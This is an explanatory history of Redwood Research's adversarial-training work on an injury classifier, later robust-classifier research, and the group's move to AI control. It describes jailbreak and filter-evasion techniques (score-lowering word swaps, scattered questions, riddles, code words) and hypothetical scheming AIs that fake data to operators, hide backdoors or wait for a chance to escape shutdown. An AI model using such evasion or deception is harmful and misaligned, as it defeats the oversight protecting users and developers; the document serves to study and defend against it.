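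The four classifiers missed only four different snippets between them, and only one of these was a clear failure. It implied that Alex had died, and the final classifier caught it while the other three missed it. All four accepted a remark about "your past life in this life", which the researchers called technically injurious because it suggests that somebody once died. The final classifier also accepted a character telling Logan, "You didn't look so good last time I saw you", which could mean that Logan had been hurt or that he had been drunk. With a stricter definition of injury, the count would have gone from one failure before adversarial training to none after it. That change is too small to mean much, but it shows how much the measured failure rate depended on how the labellers treated borderline sentences.

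### How hard was the filter to break?

The team measured each classifier's resistance to attack by timing how long contractors took to fool it. Each day, it randomly assigned each contractor a classifier without saying which one, and it collected 14 days of work. Contractors clocked in and out and used the same tools as in the third round of training, but their rewrites now had to score below the filter's real threshold. Other contractors checked that each successful rewrite still described an injury. The team then divided the total time spent on each classifier by the number of successes.

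With the tools, an attack took 13 minutes on average against the baseline and 26 against the final classifier. In a smaller experiment without the tools, the average time rose from 20 minutes to 44, a factor of 2.2 (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 3.5). Unlike the change on ordinary stories, this increase is too large to attribute to chance. Adversarial training made the classifier harder to break, at least for these contractors using these methods.

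These timings also showed that the tools helped less than earlier estimates had suggested. In May 2022 Redwood described the 13-minute attack, which cost about $8, as roughly a thousand times cheaper than searching ordinary filtered output for a failure, which would cost about $10,000. But most of that saving comes from looking for failures deliberately, which people can do without special tools. One team member guessed at the time that the tools made attacks about ten times faster. Ziegler and colleagues included a later, direct comparison in the final version of their paper, for the machine learning conference NeurIPS. It showed that the tools made attacks about 1.5 times faster against the baseline classifier and 1.7 times faster against the final one. Contractors also said that the work was much more frustrating without the tools.

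Later classifiers rejected most of the texts that had got past earlier ones, but texts that got past the final classifier worked nearly as well on its predecessors. This suggests that adversarial training was fixing old failures without introducing many new ones, and that the remaining failures had been there from the start.

One researcher also rated ten successful attacks on each classifier, without knowing which classifier they had beaten, and found those on the later classifiers somewhat less blatant. In the worst of the ten against the baseline, someone tells a character to look at his hand and adds, "It's your only one!" In the worst of the ten against the final classifier, a character in the afterlife sees her father smiling at her, which implies that he has died. One person's opinion of forty short texts is weak evidence, and researchers using the same tools later found much more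 blatant failures.

The following arithmetic, which Redwood did not publish, compares the classifier's reliability on ordinary outputs with its reliability against people trying to make it fail. Out of a million ordinary outputs, about 24,000 would contain an injury without a filter, 30 with the baseline classifier and 22 with the final one. A person reading the final system's output at ten seconds a sentence would take about 126 hours to find a failure, while a contractor trying to cause one would take 26 minutes. At that pace, the contractor would produce about 92 failures in a 40-hour week, four times as many as the final system would let through in a million ordinary outputs.

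A filter can be very reliable on average and still be easy to defeat. The failure rate is measured on the kind of text the generator tends to write, where failures can be rare even if someone free to write anything could easily find them. Adversarial training doubled the attacker's work but left the failure rate about the same, probably because the attacks were too unlike ordinary stories for training on them to help there. Average reliability is therefore a poor guide to how well a filter would work against a scheming generator.

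The significance of this doubling depends on how many more would follow. For a contractor with the tools to need a full working year (2,000 hours) to find one attack, the time per attack would have to double about twelve more times. The first doubling took nearly 19,000 adversarial snippets, and the experiment doesn't show whether the next would take more or fewer.

### What would it cost to confirm ten nines?

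Christiano had hoped for ten to thirty nines of reliability, and the final classifier had between four and five on ordinary stories. Confirming ten nines, a failure rate of one in ten billion, would take about thirty billion labels under a statistical shortcut called the rule of three. If a system fails at rate p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This chance falls to 5 per cent when np is about 3. So if people check n outputs and find no failures, they can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

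At Redwood's price of about $10,000 for 30,000 labels, the rule gives the following costs. The calculation is not Redwood's.

| Reliability to confirm | Labels needed, with no failures | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Four nines (99.99%) | 30,000 | $10,000 |
| Six nines | 3 million | $1 million |
| Eight nines | 300 million | $100 million |
| Ten nines | 30 billion | $10 billion |

Each extra nine of reliability requires testing ten times as many outputs, and a system must be considerably better than the standard to have a reasonable chance of passing. The final classifier probably had four nines of reliability, but at its estimated failure rate it would have only about an even chance of passing the test for that standard, which requires 30,000 outputs without a failure.

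Human error is an obstacle as well as cost. Redwood's labellers disagreed about 0.39 per cent of the ordinary test snippets. At that rate, a test of 30 billion outputs would produce about 117 million disagreements. If people wrongly settled on "injury" for one output in a billion, there would be about thirty false failures, and even a perfect system would not pass. Any test of ten nines needs a much clearer definition of failure than Redwood had, and a cheaper way to look for it.

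Ziegler and colleagues suggested that later work might use adaptive multilevel splitting, which estimates the probability of a rare event by dividing it into more likely steps. For example, an event with a one-in-a-billion chance might be reached through nine steps that each have a one-in-ten chance. The method keeps the samples that come closest to the event, makes varied copies of them, and repeats this until some samples reach it. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the probability of the event.

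In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) adapted this method to estimate how often small language models would choose a particular word, or part of a word, when the true probability was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They varied the model's internal activity instead of its input text because earlier searches through text often found no examples and gave an estimate of zero. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, their method beat the strongest rival on two of three models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates counted for much more, the rival could do better because it tended to guess too high, an error that someone trying to rule out catastrophes might prefer.

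Another approach is to make failures more common on purpose and then correct for it. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues altered the internal activity of chatbots to make them more willing to give harmful answers. They then weighted each answer by how much less likely the unaltered model was to give it. This matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. Even with a twentyfold saving, testing for ten nines would cost $500 million, though the saving might be larger for rarer failures.

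Developers can also extrapolate from the failures they have seen. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found that the highest probability of bad behaviour among a set of queries rises predictably as the set grows. They used this to forecast risks for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. With a test the size of Redwood's, developers could forecast risks for about 100 million queries. A system with ten nines of reliability would be expected to fail once in ten billion queries, which is a hundred times as many.

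These savings would be hard to transfer to the injury project. A program can instantly check whether a model chose a particular word, and Angell and colleagues used another model to judge whether an answer was harmful. Redwood could not use its classifier as the judge, because it wanted to count that classifier's mistakes. Redwood trusted only human labels, which cost about 33 cents each.

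## Why did the classifier fall short, and what did that show about adversarial training?

In September 2022, four months after Redwood published its results, Ziegler wrote, under the username dmz, that the first report's tone had been too positive and that the team regretted giving a misleading impression of how much it had accomplished. The correction followed complaints. On his podcast with Greenblatt, Shlegeris recalled that "a bunch of people yelled at us" and that Karnofsky's criticism was the most helpful.

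The team had hoped to be the first to demonstrate a deep learning system that avoided a hard-to-define catastrophe with extremely high reliability. It would then have removed parts of the system to find out which ones made it reliable. Because it didn't build such a system, the team could only make informed guesses about what would have worked.

### What the classifier had not learned

After the paper came out, the team checked how much the classifier had learned from roughly 6,000 adversarial examples. The team had set aside some of the tool-assisted rewrites, about two-thirds of which described an injury. The classifier gave more than 99 per cent of these set-aside rewrites less than a 50 per cent chance of describing one. It had therefore not learned from its training what these texts had in common.

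This is compatible with the doubling of attack times because the filter's threshold was only about 0.2 per cent. A text that scored 0.1 per cent before adversarial training and 1 per cent afterwards would go from accepted to rejected, even though the classifier still rated it almost certainly harmless. The training had probably raised the scores of such texts slightly without teaching the classifier to recognise the injuries in them.

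Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, also attacked the classifier with the rewriting tools. In the prompt, a couple talk quietly about walking in a garden. The continuation begins "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly", and the man then snaps out a list of patrol vehicles, personal watercraft and secret movements. The classifier gave this a 0.10 per cent chance of describing an injury, low enough to pass the filter. Thomas found the example in about 40 minutes by going over the man's last words several times and replacing many of them with whatever lowered the score most.

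This failure suggests another possible explanation for an encouraging result in the paper, that attacks on the later classifiers looked less blatant than attacks on the baseline. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledged in the final version that researchers on the team could construct worse failures than the contractors had, partly because the two groups searched differently. The contractors' attacks may have been mild because of how the contractors worked, rather than because the classifier had become good at catching worse ones.

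### Four explanations

The contractors had mostly supplied borderline injuries. In an example that Ziegler called typical, a character slits someone's throat with difficulty and then remarks that another person "made it look so damned easy yesterday". The new sentence counts as an injury because it implies that somebody else's throat was cut the day before. The contractors' instructions were to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, and an easy way to do that is to make the injury fainter. Ziegler thought the team would have had a better chance of eliminating the worst failures if it had rewarded the contractors for producing the most blatant ones and given them better tools for doing so.

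Redwood's broad definition of an injury added to this problem. Ziegler told AXRP that this definition had made sense for training but not for testing, where the classifier had to get ambiguous cases right too. Redwood had used it for both, which left no margin for error. Ziegler would have preferred to define a catastrophe narrowly and train the classifier to reject a wider range of text around it, so that a small mistake did not count as a catastrophe.

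The team had also retrained its classifier too rarely. It did so only once while contractors were collecting attacks with the final set of tools, and many contractors found a simple trick and used it repeatedly. Several thousand rewrites may therefore have exposed far fewer distinct weaknesses. If the team had retrained the classifier after every small batch, the classifier might soon have learned to resist each trick, and contractors would have had to look for other weaknesses.

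Ziegler's most worrying suggestion was that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier recognising the style of the attacks. Replacing words one at a time to lower the classifier's score produces odd prose. A classifier that treats odd prose as a warning sign will be harder to fool with these attacks, even if it is no better at recognising injuries. Ziegler expected researchers to face the same problem all the way up to AI powerful enough to transform society, because a model can become robust to particular attacks without becoming robust in general.

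The experiments give this suspicion some support. It would explain why adversarial training did not help on ordinary stories, which don't read like attacks, and why the classifier became more cautious about the rewrites without recognising the injuries in them. But the paper also contains some evidence against it. Tool-assisted attacks took longer against each successive classifier, including the two trained only on handwritten and paraphrased attacks, so some benefit carried over from those attacks to tool-assisted ones. A better test would have timed attacks unlike any in the training data against both the first classifier and the last. Thomas's attack comes closest to this, but one success by one researcher, with no matching attempt on the baseline, cannot show whether the final classifier was any harder to break in that way.

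### Catastrophes that require competence

The remaining explanation was the choice of task. The injury classifier could fail by misunderstanding a passage, and even an aligned model would sometimes do that. Ziegler and colleagues thought many of the classifier's failures came from its small size. They expected a larger model to do much better but still leave them in "qualitatively the same situation", since the best models of the time failed to understand many things that people understand. Improving the score by using a larger model would also have taught them little about alignment.

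The catastrophes that most concerned Redwood take skill to cause. Ziegler's example was an AI that hacks into the data centre where it runs, shows its operators false data so that everything looks fine, and then takes power from people. An AI is very unlikely to do this by accident. Ziegler argued that an AI with the right incentives should find such a catastrophe easy to avoid, because it only has to refrain from causing one. Ziegler called this one of the team's main reasons for optimism about alignment.

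To study these "competent catastrophes" with stories, Redwood would have counted only injuries that the new sentence described vividly, and it would have trained the story generator itself to avoid them instead of filtering its output. A very weak generator would then almost never fail, because it could write a vivid injury only by chance. A generator that did fail would have learned something about how people describe injuries, and Redwood hoped this would also help it learn not to write them. Ziegler told AXRP that narrowing the definition would not be enough by itself, since a model could still fail without acting deliberately.

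Shlegeris and Christiano had both noticed in 2021 that honest mistakes are a poor stand-in for treachery, and the proposal returned to this problem. The experiments showed how much trouble honest mistakes could cause.

The argument for optimism is also incomplete, because it establishes that a capable AI could avoid a catastrophe but not that training would make it want to. A scheming AI would have the same knowledge and could use it to pass the tests. Almost all of the difficulty lies in providing what Ziegler called "the right incentives", and one reader of the retrospective, Kay Kozaronek, asked what he meant by the phrase.

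### What Redwood concluded at the time

Redwood concluded only that it should not expect robustness on a hard task while making many mistakes. It did not regard the project as evidence that adversarial training could not work, because showing that would have required carrying out the method well and still failing. Ziegler thought that poor choices in the training process could explain the results, and that the results gave little evidence about easier tasks and better execution.

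The team planned to keep working on simple tasks where a program could check for failures. It wanted to know how best to search for adversarial examples in language models, and whether training on weak attacks could protect a model against strong ones. It was also testing whether models could be updated less often if each batch of attacks was more varied, and whether simple forms of relaxed adversarial training worked. The interpretability team had begun examining some of the small models from this work, and its findings had already suggested a few attacks.

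Rubi Hudson, a reader, asked why Redwood was ending the injury project when it had so many ideas for fixing it. Ziegler replied that the team could learn faster from toy problems, and that making the changes would basically mean starting again anyway. But he had also told AXRP that researchers would eventually have to work on tasks where people judge the failures, because an automatic checker tempts them to consult it far more often than they could consult people. At the time, the team planned to return to more sophisticated tasks later.

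These plans count against the claim that disappointment with adversarial training moved Redwood to control. In September 2022 Ziegler, who knew the failures best, wanted to do more adversarial training and had a team already working on a list of questions about it. Redwood was moving from realistic tasks to toy ones but had not yet given up the method. Ziegler's stated reason for the move was speed, which is also a good reason for someone who still believes in a method and has just spent a year on one slow experiment. The move may still have been a retreat, since people often lose confidence in stages.

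Shlegeris later judged the project more harshly, saying that it had gone "kind of surprisingly badly" and that the team had many conceptual confusions. He was still surprised that other people had not adopted the rewriting tools, because, he said, "we did actually find that our stuff worked well".

### Is twice as hard to break good enough?

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where Redwood posted its results, questioned them as soon as they appeared in May 2022. Habryka had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude, enough to make it impossible for an unaided person to find a failure. Redwood had only doubled the time an attacker needed to find one. Repeated doublings might eventually amount to a safety guarantee, but Habryka guessed that the first was much easier to achieve than the rest would be.

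A member of the team replied that Redwood had also hoped for more and had made more progress on attack than on defence, but gave reasons to expect the balance to shift. About 4,900 tool-assisted examples were not many for a model of this size to learn from, and larger models learn more from each example. Larger models also cost more to build, so adversarial training would be a smaller share of the total cost. The team member believed the classifier was already robust by the standards of machine learning, and guessed that an unaided person would need at least several hours to find a clear-cut failure.

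Nobody had tested that guess on the final classifier. Thomas later found a clear-cut failure in 40 minutes with the tools, but the team believed they were especially helpful for attacks of that kind, so finding one without them could still take several hours. Even that would fall far short of what Habryka had wanted. Habryka's criticism of the results holds up well, but it did not extend to the decision to try. In a later review, Habryka called the classifier a reasonable project to work towards and praised Redwood for admitting that it had overstated its success.

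Quintin Pope raised a different objection in a comment below the post by dmz. Pope gave Thomas's example to GPT-3, which was much larger than the classifier. GPT-3 answered incorrectly when asked directly whether the text contained violence or injury, but it identified the death when Pope had it go through the text one sentence at a time, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. Pope had reworded the prompt because a more common version produced confused reasoning, but had not cherry-picked the answer.

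Thomas replied that it was unsurprising that another model got the example right, because the attack had targeted Redwood's classifier. Thomas thought the relevant test was how easily someone could find failures in GPT-3 by attacking it with the same tools. Pope answered that GPT-3 had been wrong until it reasoned step by step, so the reasoning had made the difference, not just the change of model. Pope agreed that it would be interesting to attack a classifier that reasoned this way, but noted that Redwood's tools needed a continuous score, which GPT-3's written answer did not provide. Instead of a conservative threshold, Pope suggested asking the model several times and rejecting a text if enough of the answers mentioned violence.

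Pope had found an easy way to correct a mistake that a larger model also made, and Thomas was right that correcting one mistake is little evidence of how many others an attacker could find. Later evidence suggests that step-by-step reasoning helps less than training a classifier for the task. Anthropic compared small classifiers it had trained for this purpose with a larger model that it only prompted to judge each text, in one version after reasoning step by step. The trained classifiers stopped more attacks and wrongly refused fewer ordinary requests.

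### Robust classifiers since 2022

That comparison came from a project much like Redwood's. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wanted to stop people from using Anthropic's chatbot to help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One classifier checked the user's request and another checked the reply as the chatbot wrote it. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of rules for what to allow and block, and had a language model produce examples of both. They made more examples by translating these, rewording them and disguising them with known jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a chatbot to ignore its safety rules. Another program wrote new attacks to add to the training data.

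The researchers offered outsiders up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one strategy that works on nearly all the dangerous questions in a subject. About 183 people made a serious attempt, spending an estimated total of 4,720 hours (90 per cent interval 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody submitted a method that got the model to answer all ten test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

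This version refused about 44 per cent of ordinary requests. That much caution was acceptable in Redwood's story filter, but a chatbot that cautious is not much use. Sharma and colleagues then built a second version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent on automated tests. Thomas's reply to Pope applies to this figure too, because the attacks in an automated test do not adapt to the system being tested.

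People who did adapt their attacks got past the defenses. The Decoder (2025) reported that somebody passed all eight levels of a public challenge in February 2025, after about 300,000 messages and 3,700 hours of collective effort. Anthropic later said that one participant in its bug bounty had found a universal jailbreak.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) kept attacking the older design and found more weaknesses. Some attackers scattered a dangerous question through a harmless-looking document and told the chatbot to reassemble it. Others had the chatbot reply in riddles or replace the names of chemicals with harmless words, so a classifier that checked only the replies did not flag them. The researchers responded with a classifier that read the reply together with the request, and then with versions that used less compute. In the final system, a simple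 detector monitors the chatbot's internal activity and passes anything suspicious to a full classifier. The table gives the results for each design. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
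| One classifier reading both together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Internal detector, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks without anyone finding a universal jailbreak. Contractors working without tools took an average of 44 minutes to break Redwood's final classifier, so at that rate they would have broken it about 2,400 times in the same number of hours.

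The comparison favors Anthropic, however, because its attackers had a harder task. They had to find a single method that worked on most of a set of questions, while Redwood's contractors could watch the score change as they edited and needed to get only one injury past the classifier. By Redwood's standard of no failures, the 2025 system failed repeatedly. In more than 30 of the submitted reports, attackers got a sufficiently detailed answer to the easiest question, and in four they got one to the hardest.

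A single vulnerability is also too few to show that the final system is better than its predecessors. Even if it had been as weak as the oldest design in the table, there would have been about a 12 per cent chance of finding at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. (This calculation, which is not Anthropic's, treats every attempt as equally likely to succeed.) The third design's record is another reason for caution. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak for it, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the programme did, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

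### Was the method or the attempt at fault?

Anthropic's experience supports several of Redwood's explanations. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes on the same data and found that the larger ones were consistently more robust. More training data also helped, and a greater variety of disguises generally did too. The researchers updated their classifiers whenever they noticed a weakness. They also trained on a wide range of harmful text but counted only a narrow, serious kind of failure, which is close to the safety margin Ziegler wished Redwood had left. The small model, the few thousand similar attacks and the vague boundary therefore did handicap Redwood's project, and a better attempt could have gone much further.

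It's less clear how much adversarial training contributed. Anthropic's program wrote attacks from descriptions of known jailbreaks, whether or not those attacks fooled the current classifier, and much of the training data came from the written rules. In preliminary experiments, Sharma and colleagues had also tried training the chatbot itself to resist attacks that had succeeded against it. The resistance did not carry over reliably, for instance from ordinary text to computer code, which was one reason they turned to classifiers. Redwood had planned the opposite move, from a classifier to a generator that needed no filter, but Anthropic's result suggests that such a generator would have been harder to make robust.

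The results also leave open whether any amount of adversarial training could achieve Redwood's original goal, which was to rule out even one failure by a system that might be waiting for its chance. Anthropic's classifiers have made attacks slow, expensive and less useful, which is valuable when the attacker is a person who may give up or get caught. But people who kept trying have found a way past each improved version, although they had found only one serious weakness in the latest by January 2026. This fits Christiano's warning, made before the injury project began, that a search for failures will probably miss some.

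One of Anthropic's measurements is more encouraging about using filters against a hostile AI. Cunningham and colleagues had a chatbot answer difficult science questions using each of two disguises that attackers had found. Its accuracy fell from 74 per cent to 49 per cent with one disguise and to 32 per cent with the other. A scheming AI that had to hide its meaning from a filter might likewise do worse at difficult tasks. But people imposed these disguises on the chatbot, and an AI that chose its own might lose less accuracy.

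Redwood's project seems to have contributed little to any of this. Shlegeris asked Ethan Perez, one of the senior researchers on Anthropic's project, whether the injury paper had helped, and Perez said it had not, or not very much. Sharma and colleagues do not cite the injury paper, but they cite Redwood's paper on AI control as an example of a threat that their classifiers could be adapted to, and they thank Shlegeris and Greenblatt for feedback. Shlegeris thought the main difference between the projects was that Redwood had used "kind of a dumb and fake definition of failure" and had not thought of language models as something people would ask questions of. Greenblatt said that Redwood should perhaps have written a version of the Constitutional Classifiers paper itself in 2022 or 2023, and that it wasn't obvious to him that this had been impossible.

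If Greenblatt is right, Redwood stopped working on robust classifiers before finding out how far they could go. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 cannot explain that decision, because it did not exist yet. The best-known finding against adversarial training also came too late to explain it. *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper that came out after the control paper, reported that adversarial training can teach a model to hide a planted bad behaviour instead of removing it.

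## What led Redwood from the classifier to AI control?

Redwood put most of its effort into other research for more than a year before it turned to control. On their podcast, Shlegeris and Greenblatt said that they were disappointed with interpretability just before that turn, and that the work on control grew out of a question somebody asked them in a meeting.

### Two research teams

For the first six months, everyone at Redwood worked on the injury project. That was about six people at first, and more as Redwood hired. After Redwood divided its research in late 2021, only four people stayed on the project, and interpretability became the other main line of work.

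Shlegeris gave several reasons for taking up interpretability, and none was a complaint about the classifier. Chris Olah and other researchers at Anthropic had shared unpublished work on how language models compute their answers, and it looked promising. Christiano thought the idea was reasonable and suggested places to start. Shlegeris also expected the work to suit him because he thought he was better than most people in AI safety at inventing mathematical concepts. He now considers that a bad reason because that skill turned out not to matter most.

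Redwood could start on interpretability without giving up adversarial training because it was growing fast. It planned to double its technical staff every six months and did so once, by January 2022. By the middle of that year it had about 20 people, including interns. In December 2021 it ran a three-week boot camp that taught machine learning to about 40 people interested in AI safety. Greenblatt first came to Redwood to write teaching material for the boot camp, then stayed to do research.

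### Relaxed adversarial training

Greenblatt first worked on the theory of relaxed adversarial training, which is meant to avoid the main weakness of ordinary adversarial training. In the ordinary method, the attacker has to produce an actual input that makes the model fail, which is sometimes impossible in practice even when the input is easy to describe. For example, the injury paper discusses a model that misbehaves only on inputs with a very rare hash. An attacker who has studied the model could describe this trigger in one line, but would almost certainly never find a text that sets it off.

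In relaxed adversarial training, the attacker only has to supply the description. An overseer estimates how the model would behave on inputs that fit it, and the developers train the model to improve that estimate. If α stands for an input fitting the description and C for unacceptable behaviour, they are trying to reduce

P(α) × P(C | α),

where P(α) is the chance that an input in real use fits the description, and P(C | α) is the chance that the model then behaves unacceptably.

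In the hash example, P(C | α) is 1 but P(α) is about 10^-24 for a random input, so the product is negligible. The method would be more useful against a trigger that is hard to fake in training but common afterwards. For example, an AI might wait for convincing proof that its developers can no longer switch it off. If the developers can't forge that proof, they will never see in training how the AI responds to it. But they can still describe the proof, and the AI may well come across it in a long deployment.

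The hard part is estimating P(C | α) without an input to run the model on. Somebody would have to work it out from the model's internals, for instance by putting the model into the state it would be in if it believed it had seen the proof. That requires knowing what the internal states mean. Better interpretability, Redwood's other line of research, would therefore have helped adversarial training.

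Greenblatt said this work was pure theory for a while, with no actual models, and "didn't go anywhere". Shlegeris remembered a time when they thought their friends at the Alignment Research Center might make enough theoretical progress in a couple of months to give them a good solution to alignment. That didn't happen, and Greenblatt moved on to interpretability.

By August 2022, the interpretability team had a different use in mind for its work. Ziegler told Filan that the team hoped to help with "eliciting latent knowledge", the Alignment Research Center's name for the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows when people cannot check its answers. That problem belongs to the supervision half of Christiano's division of alignment, while Ziegler's own team was still working on the high-stakes half.

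### Poor scores for interpretability

Researchers often support an explanation of a model by changing one of the model's parts and showing that its behaviour changes as predicted. This can show that the part matters, but not how much of the behaviour it accounts for. Redwood developed a method called causal scrubbing to measure this.

Suppose somebody claims that a model checks whether brackets balance by counting the open ones and ignoring the words in between. If so, two texts with the same brackets but different words should be interchangeable for this purpose. Researchers can run the model on one text, replace the internal values that supposedly carry the count with those from the other text, and see whether the model still gets the answer right. If it does worse, the explanation is incomplete. For example, if scrambling all the relevant values raises the model's average error from 1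 to 2, and the replacements that the explanation allows raise it to 1.6, the explanation accounts for 40 per cent of the model's performance.

When Redwood scored explanations that people had offered over the years, Shlegeris found the numbers "pretty unimpressive". The team had believed some of these explanations were good, and the results shook them.

Greenblatt became pessimistic for a different reason. He had been studying how small language models, with two to four layers, choose between "is" and "was" as the next word. He picked this behaviour because it makes a fairly large difference to a model's accuracy, whereas he thought other researchers tended to pick behaviours that were easy to explain. He separated the effects of individual words from those of word combinations, and found many small rules. For example, a capitalised word might get a little more weight, and another effect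 would partly cancel it. He found no compact way to write the rules down, and no obvious way to reproduce the model's choices except by training another model. Redwood never published most of this work.

The doubts became pressing around December 2022, while Redwood was running a training programme in interpretability. During a week's break, Shlegeris walked around the empty classroom, asking himself whether the research deserved so much of Redwood's effort. He and Greenblatt had also been trying to specify what interpretability would be useful for. For the specific uses they thought of, there was very often an easier method that did not involve explaining the model in terms people could understand.

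These doubts went deeper than those in the September retrospective on the classifier, where the team blamed its choice of task and its training process but still thought well of adversarial training. Shlegeris and Greenblatt came to question whether interpretability was worth pursuing even if they did it well. Shlegeris now says that Redwood should not have done interpretability at all, though he still sees some value in the field. He does not say the same of adversarial training in his account of Redwood's history, where his regrets about the classifier are mostly about how Redwood ran the project.

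### Looking for a use for model internals

In the first half of 2023, after these doubts but before it turned to control, Redwood looked for problems on which access to a model's internal workings would give researchers an advantage over studying only its inputs and outputs, though it no longer aimed to explain those workings.

Greenblatt described three attempts. One was to detect backdoors, hidden triggers for bad behaviour, as they go off. The team began with complicated methods that drew on causal scrubbing, and was slow to discover that simple ones worked better. Another involved consistency losses, which penalise a model in training for inconsistent answers. The team wrote up many ideas but never found an experiment it was excited about.

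The third was a benchmark for measurement tampering, in which an AI makes the sensors report success without succeeding at the task. Greenblatt still thinks this was a sensible problem to study. But the available models were too weak to be good test subjects, the team took a long time to find settings it liked, and simple methods again worked best.

Shlegeris thought this period was a step in the right direction. The team had learned to try the simplest method first and compare everything else with it, which he believed was a response to its earlier mistakes. But he also thought the team had chosen strange and abstract problems.

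Meanwhile, Redwood was shrinking. Many of its 2022 employees were temporary, and others left when the leadership lost interest in interpretability. Greenblatt recalled that in early 2023 or a little later, Shlegeris and Thomas decided that Redwood had become too big and lacked focus. Redwood had four full-time staff by the time it wrote the control paper.

### Ajeya Cotra's question

The work on control began in a meeting with Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, Redwood's main funder. As Shlegeris remembers it, she suggested spending the last 20 minutes on "what you would do if you had to align AIs right now".

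Shlegeris had been giving talks on nearly the same question for years. He would ask how a company about to build very powerful AI could minimize the chance of an AI takeover, if it were willing to go somewhat slower or accept a somewhat worse product for safety. In the 2021 talks, he often listed what people would do if they faced the problem then and how they might improve on it. He regrets that he didn't think to use those lists to choose his own research.

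This time the discussion continued after the meeting. Greenblatt spent two weeks on the question, then about two months, and it became more or less his full-time job. Some of the work led nowhere, such as an analysis that used microeconomics to study how quickly AI might speed up its own development.

Greenblatt and Shlegeris noticed that nearly all the promising measures they could clearly describe would prevent AIs from doing something, detect it if they did, or set up checks and balances. They generalised from these measures to the idea of control. Greenblatt said the purpose of each measure became much clearer once they had stated their assumptions, including that the AIs were conspiring against them. They also came to put more value on measures that researchers could test and improve quickly, though he now thinks they somewhat overrated this.

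Finding a good experiment took about another month. Shlegeris said the whole control project took around four months, with an average of two or three people working on it. Neither man dated the meeting with Cotra. If the paper came out in December 2023 after four months of work, the project started around August. Two or three months of planning before that would put the meeting in roughly May or June, eight or nine months after the retrospective on the classifier.

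Shlegeris found the last part of the year exciting. In October or November he was revising presentations of an overall safety plan that relied heavily on control, and he felt for the first time that he understood such a plan from start to finish.

He and Greenblatt then seriously considered closing Redwood. They would publish the paper, write some blog posts and go to work at AI companies, where they thought they could best put control into practice. They eventually decided against it. Since they were willing to consider closing Redwood, they had probably not taken up control just to give it a new purpose after two disappointing research programmes.

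### Who says that the classifier led to control?

Longterm Wiki's *Redwood Research*, a reference page that draws heavily on other people's posts, comes closest to explicitly claiming that the injury classifier project led to AI control. After quoting Shlegeris's poor opinion of the project, it says that "this experience influenced Redwood's strategic direction". It also describes Redwood's research as three phases (adversarial robustness, interpretability and control), "each building on lessons from the previous".

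The support for the first statement is weak. It is a remark, credited to Redwood's leadership, that early interpretability research meant pursuing moonshots instead of modest improvements. Shlegeris said something similar on the podcast, but he was explaining why interpretability had been a poor fit for Redwood and did not mention the classifier. If the remark explains any change of direction, it is the move away from interpretability.

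In their history of Redwood, Shlegeris and Greenblatt, who were directly involved, never give the classifier's difficulties as a reason for working on control. They come closest when explaining why the staff shrank. Shlegeris says everyone who had been doing adversarial training left, "basically because that project wasn't going super well". This explains why those people left, but the people who stayed may have had other reasons for what they did next.

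In the spring of 2023, anonymous critics of Redwood wrote on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, that the classifier's failure was unsurprising, since other researchers had spent nearly a decade failing at similar problems. They partly blamed a shortage of senior machine learning researchers for at least two disruptive changes of direction at Redwood. The control paper came out months later, so they had earlier changes in mind.

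In a reply to the critique, Nate Thomas agreed that Redwood was producing too little research. He blamed this in substantial part on the organization's structure and insufficiently solid management practices. Those problems would be a reason to reorganize, but they don't explain why Redwood chose control over any other subject.

Longterm Wiki lists Open Philanthropy grants to Redwood of about $9.4 million in 2021, $10.7 million in 2022 and $5.3 million in 2023. All three were for general support, so their stated purposes don't show whether Open Philanthropy wanted Redwood to drop one line of research or take up another. Cotra's question is the only recorded contribution to the start of control from anyone at Open Philanthropy, and according to Shlegeris, she did not mention the classifier.

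The claim that the classifier's difficulties led Redwood to AI control is therefore an inference. It could still be true, because people often don't give all their reasons and may not know all of them.

### The case for the inference

The setback helped end adversarial training at Redwood. By August 2022, a month before the retrospective, Ziegler's team had turned to simpler tasks. An adviser to this follow-up work wrote in 2023 that Redwood stopped the work after several months because it had made less progress than it wanted. This account and what Shlegeris said about the staff leaving are good evidence that people at Redwood lost confidence in adversarial training, or at least decided to spend their time on other things.

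The injury results were only part of the reason the team stopped, however. In September 2022 it had seen those results and still wanted to continue. The classifier's failure led it to try simpler tasks, and it stopped after those results were disappointing too. The adviser thought the work had been slow partly because the team didn't know the existing research well enough.

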